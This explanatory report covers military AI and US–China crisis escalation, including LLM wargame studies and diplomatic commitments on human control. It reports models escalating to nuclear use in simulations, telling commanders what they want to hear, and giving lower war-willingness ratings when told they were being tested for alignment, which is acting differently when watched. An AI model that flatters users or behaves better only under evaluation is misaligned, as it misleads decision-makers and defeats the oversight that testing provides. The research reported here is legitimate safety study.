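Rapid adoption is easiest to defend for software that can only warn against a strike. After Minab, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A program that compares old and new satellite pictures might have flagged the wall around the school, and a false alarm would have taken a reviewer only a few minutes to check. But like Skitka's students, reviewers might stop checking for themselves and treat the absence of a warning as proof that a target is safe to hit.

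## Could military AI turn a crisis into war, and what have the two governments agreed?

Military AI could help turn a crisis into a war that neither government wants, even if a person approves every shot. Software could give leaders wrong information, and they might not question it for fear of acting too late. No known war has started this way, and the experiments that simulate the danger are weak evidence of how real governments would behave. Washington and Beijing have agreed in general terms to keep people involved in decisions to use force, but they have published no rules that either could enforce.

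One false report has already come close to causing a confrontation. A chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo as parts for nuclear weapons. If American forces had boarded the ship, Beijing would have had to decide how to respond while American commanders still believed they had found a nuclear shipment.

### Less time and wrong warnings

President Kennedy learned of Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962, and most of his advisers at first favoured bombing them. He took six days to settle on a naval blockade and announce it. A leader whose staff can produce a strike plan in a minute may feel less able to wait, especially if the other side can plan as quickly. Many smaller Cold War conflicts could have drawn the great powers into fighting each other. Kempkey and colleagues think governments avoided this partly because they kept talking and had hours to decide, and expect AI to shorten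 that time.

Faster planning software could give a president more time to decide. If planners finish in ten minutes what used to take two hours, the president could spend the other 110 minutes thinking. But a president who expects to lose satellites or ships in that time will probably not wait. Each side's ability to strike quickly gives the other a reason to strike first, which makes the security dilemma especially dangerous here.

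Governments used computers to estimate the risk of war long before modern AI. In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, used a computer program that compared Soviet and American power using about 40,000 weighted pieces of data. The results showed the Soviet Union falling behind, which probably added to its leaders' fear of a surprise attack. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany on alert. Historians disagree about how close this came to war.

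The PLA holds exercises around Taiwan so often that most warnings from software meant to detect an attack could be false. Suppose an American program flags 95 per cent of real preparations for an attack but also 2 per cent of harmless exercises, and that one exercise in 1,000 hides preparations for a real attack. Out of 100,000 exercises, the program would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 1,998. Fewer than 5 per cent of its warnings would be right.

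If a second program with the same accuracy also raised the alarm, using independent evidence, the chance of a real attack would rise to about 69 per cent. If it used the same satellite pictures as the first, the second alarm might add no further evidence of an attack. An officer who saw both warnings on one map could easily assume they were independent.

### Drones and nuclear forces

Incidents involving uncrewed craft have so far stayed small. Leaders are under less pressure to retaliate when no crew has died. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines, and China returned it five days later. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

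But governments may also take greater risks with craft they are willing to lose. They may send drones closer to an opponent's ships than they would send sailors, and shoot more readily at the opponent's drones. It can also be hard to tell whether anybody ordered a collision. The drone boat that capsized its towboat in 2025 was following its software. If it had rammed a Chinese frigate, Chinese officers would have had little reason to believe that explanation.

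The danger is much greater if a crisis threatens nuclear forces. China keeps some of its nuclear missiles on trucks and submarines so that an enemy cannot destroy them all at once. Software that finds missile launchers for a conventional war could also help find nuclear ones. China's DF-26 missile, which can reach Guam, can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so American forces might unintentionally destroy part of China's nuclear arsenal. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argued in 2017 that a conventional American campaign could make Beijing fear for its nuclear forces and consider using them. The United States has a similar worry, because the PLA wants to use AI to hunt submarines and some American submarines carry nuclear missiles.

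Finding every launcher would be extremely hard. Suppose China had 100 mobile launchers and American forces had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average five would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Even with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, the chance of destroying them all would be only about 37 per cent. This calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', but one flaw in how their crews hide or communicate could expose many of them together.

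Chinese leaders might still act on an exaggerated fear. If they believed that AI had made their missile launchers easy to find, they might prepare to fire their missiles as soon as they had warning of an attack. The Pentagon reports that China is already developing the ability to launch nuclear missiles before incoming warheads land. Launching that quickly would leave Chinese leaders only minutes to judge whether a warning was real.

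### An imagined collision near Taiwan

Suppose the PLA is holding a large exercise east of Taiwan while an American drone boat watches.

| Minute | What happens | What American officers see | What Chinese officers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | PLA jamming cuts the boat's radio link | A lost signal near a Chinese warship | A routine part of the exercise |
| 5 | The boat swerves around some debris and hits a Chinese uncrewed vessel | Nothing, because the link is down | An American boat ramming one of theirs |
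| 15 | American software combines the lost signal with reports of landing ships taking on fuel | An AI-written summary that a blockade may have begun | No explanation from the Americans |
| 30 | American aircraft leave Okinawa in case China attacks the base | A sensible precaution | A software warning of a possible air strike |
| 45 | The PLA jams American satellites and moves missile launchers out of their garrisons | A map that has partly stopped updating, and launchers that could soon fire | A sensible precaution |

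People made all the important decisions, so both governments could truthfully say that they had kept humans in control. An American general sent the aircraft away from Okinawa, and a Chinese general ordered the jamming. But each acted on software that had accurately reported much of what its sensors detected and misinterpreted it.

Officers on either side could stop the escalation. An American analyst might notice that the boat had lost its link during every previous Chinese exercise. A Chinese officer might doubt that the United States would start a war with one small boat, but anyone who contradicts a warning during a purge takes a personal risk. An American commander could call to say that the boat was out of control. Chinese officers might not believe it, but they would have another explanation to consider.

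Calls like this have often failed. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts for hours. In February 2023 China's defence minister refused to take a call from Washington after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

### Language models play out nuclear crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave in a crisis by having them play national leaders. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the most detailed experiment so far. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two imaginary nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

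On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then chose a public signal and a secret action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The score reflected who controlled the disputed territory, and a model that got five points ahead won outright. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes replaced an action with a more extreme one and notified only the model whose action it had changed.

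| Model | Wins against rivals, no deadline | Wins against rivals, with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14%, both times through an accident |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7%, by choice |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. The models had eight ways to make a concession and never used any of them. The opponent reduced its own level of force after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

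Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Without one, it was so cautious that it lost every game against a rival. When it had to win by a certain turn, it used nuclear weapons in every game. In one game it mostly showed restraint for 18 turns, then ordered nuclear strikes on military targets on the last turn. The accident rule turned those strikes into all-out war. A military that tested such a model without time pressure might wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

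Payne's games are a poor forecast of a real crisis, partly because the rules reward escalation. The player who takes the more extreme action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so a player who concedes usually loses territory. Accidents are also far too common. The program altered 5 to 15 per cent of nuclear-level actions. At 10 per cent, two players who each took ten such actions would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one accident (1 − 0.9²⁰). Payne reports that 86 per cent of the games had at least one.

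The instructions also described one of the leaders as unpredictable and very willing to take risks. No people played the same games for comparison. Payne responds to the objection that the Cold War setting steered the models by pointing out that they behaved very differently within it. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear posturing in 40 turns. That is good evidence that the setting did not dictate the outcome, but it does not show how any of the models would advise a real general. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that the effect of deadlines is hard to isolate because the games with deadlines used different scenarios. All three developers have since released newer models.

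The first studies of this kind appeared in 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues gave an imaginary crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but could be more aggressive and changed markedly with the details of the scenario.

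A larger test produced much less nuclear war than Payne's games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested eight models on thousands of variations of 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and each model chose actual use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers. The contrast suggests that the long contests and the scoring were a major reason nuclear attacks were so frequent in Payne's games.

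The models' inconsistency should worry a military user more. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The two least consistent models, DeepSeek and GLM, also chose nuclear options most often. PLA notices have asked for versions of both. But ERNIE, another Chinese model, chose nuclear options least often, so the results do not show that Chinese models are more aggressive.

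The study also has no human answers for comparison. Its multiple-choice format left out steps such as consulting allies or asking for more information, and all the questions were in English. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese, so a PLA officer who asked in Chinese might get different advice.

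A crisis over Taiwan would involve more than two governments, since Taiwan and probably Japan would also have to decide what to do. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found that having several powers in a game made war 5 to 30 percentage points more common for all four models it tested.

Testing a model may also make it look safer than it is. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start various wars. The average rating was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when Chupilkin added a sentence saying that the models were being tested for alignment with human values. The chance of winning had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without that sentence, while the number of civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 when it was included. The scenarios were very simple and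 the added sentence was unusually blunt, but all 20 models gave lower ratings when they were told about the test.

### Flattery and reassurance

The PLA's own newspaper has warned about a different weakness, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, describes a *PLA Daily* article of 9 June that called this tendency a "severe threat" that could confirm a commander's prejudices, hide other options and make miscalculation more likely. If a Chinese general in the imagined collision asked whether the departing aircraft fitted the pattern of a coming strike, such a model would agree, but it might agree just as readily if asked whether they were fleeing one.

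The article is good evidence that some people in the PLA understand the problem, but not that the PLA has solved it.

Better information could also calm a crisis. Software that checked pictures of every Chinese port could show that the landing ships had no troops aboard, and that a blockade or invasion that day was therefore much less likely. American analysts similarly learned from satellite pictures that the supposed Soviet lead in missiles did not exist. Kempkey and colleagues allow that crisis-management technology could offset some of the dangers they describe.

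The effect probably depends on what the information is about. Evidence that the other side is not preparing to attack is reassuring, but knowing where its nuclear launchers are may reassure one government while frightening the other. Good information also cannot prevent a war that one side has chosen. In early 2022 the United States clearly saw Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine and publicised them, but Russia still invaded.

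### From Lima to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and no second round followed under President Biden. That July, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Biden and Xi nevertheless agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting.

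The Lima statement probably required neither side to give up much, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have now made some version of the same promise. The promise covers the decision to launch but not the software that informs it, and the mistakes in the imagined collision arose in that software.

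Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and the differences between their governments' accounts of the meeting are a reason to read later accounts carefully. The White House reported that the two leaders had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and shared the goal of ridding North Korea of nuclear weapons. Chinese statements did not affirm either point, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. Both governments used the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* explains that Beijing gave it a broader political meaning, which included keeping competition within "proper limits".

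Chinese and American officials discussed AI again in September, during trade consultations before Xi's state visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). American officials then announced plans for a communication line for AI incidents before the two leaders met. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

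On 26 September the two governments published matching commitments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reported that the White House described much the same arrangements but called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua's announcement used "artificial intelligence". The difference in wording would matter if Washington later argued that the channel covered only the most advanced models, or if Beijing argued that it covered all AI.

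Both governments also said they would speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries. China's foreign ministry went further and said they had agreed to sign a memorandum on the subject, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The one-page Chinese statement gave few details, and public reports do not make clear whether the memorandum has been signed. After a collision at sea, the memorandum could be more useful than the AI channel, because the officers involved would need to reach each other whether or not they knew that software was to blame.

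US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest description of the AI dialogue in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries would share methods for testing models and warn each other directly of serious incidents. Bessent also expected them to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails, wanting to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

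Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, cites only Bessent for this and quotes neither the text of an agreement nor a Chinese official.

Bessent also described the scope of the agreement in different ways. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Later in the interview he mentioned only major operations. The broader version would require a person to take part every time a warship's automatic Phalanx gun fired at an incoming missile, while the narrower one would allow a drone boat to attack a ship on its own as long as a person had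 ordered the campaign.

It is plausible that Xi agreed to something like this, because Beijing has repeatedly said that AI should not replace human decision-makers in war. But Bessent, who does not command any forces, was presenting the understanding as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. Until both governments publish the same wording, it is better to treat the understanding as one official's account of a conversation.

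It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue planned for November took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, but the Reuters report of his interview after the meeting does not mention a session. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Wider talks on military AI

The United States has gone from promoting voluntary international rules on military AI to declining to join some of them. In February 2023 it launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 countries, but not China, have endorsed. At a conference in The Hague that same month, the United States and China both supported a general call for responsible use. When the conference met again in Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed document, but China did not. At the third meeting, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35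 of the 85 countries attending supported a declaration, but neither the United States nor China joined them.

China has sounded more willing than the United States to accept a ban on autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing. In 2018 Chinese diplomats at the United Nations in Geneva supported banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. China then said that such a weapon must, among other things, kill indiscriminately and be impossible to stop once started, so the ban would not cover a drone that chose its own targets if someone could shut it off.

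The United States has opposed a new treaty, arguing that existing laws of war are sufficient. In 2023 it voted for a UN resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons, while China abstained, but it voted against a later resolution in November 2025. Neither country has accepted a binding limit on a weapon it is known to want.

### Which promises could anyone check?

Outsiders can count missile silos from space, but they cannot see whether a person made a decision. An American satellite photograph of a Chinese drone boat attacking a ship would look the same whether an officer had chosen the target, approved a computer's recommendation after three seconds, or never seen the target at all. Engineers could also change the officer's role with a software update, so even an inspector inside the headquarters would learn only how the system worked that day.

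A government could also technically keep a promise of human involvement by having one officer click "accept" a thousand times, and automation bias makes such uncritical approval more likely. A meaningful promise would have to specify which decisions need approval, what the officer must see and how long the officer has. Neither government is likely to reveal these details, since an opponent could use them to work out how quickly that government's forces can react.

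The United States and China would not solve the problem by testing each other's models. Neither would hand over its best targeting software, and Chupilkin's results suggest that a language model might give more peaceful answers if it detected that inspectors were testing it.

Some smaller steps would be much easier to check. The United States and China could each make test calls on the incident channel at random times and record how long the other takes to answer. The United States and Russia test their hotline every hour. Washington and Beijing could also publish the planned military memorandum, so that officers and outsiders know what it requires. Advance notices of exercises are also easy to check against the exercises themselves, and the two countries already have a 2014 agreement on notifying each other of major military activities.

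Rules for how drones behave around ships may be the most useful of these steps. The two countries signed rules for encounters between their warships and aircraft in 2014, and they could add a minimum distance for uncrewed craft. They could also require these craft to broadcast that they are uncrewed, though either side could turn the signal off or fake it. Violating the minimum distance would be harder to hide, because the ship's radar and cameras would record how close the drone came, whether a person or software was steering it.
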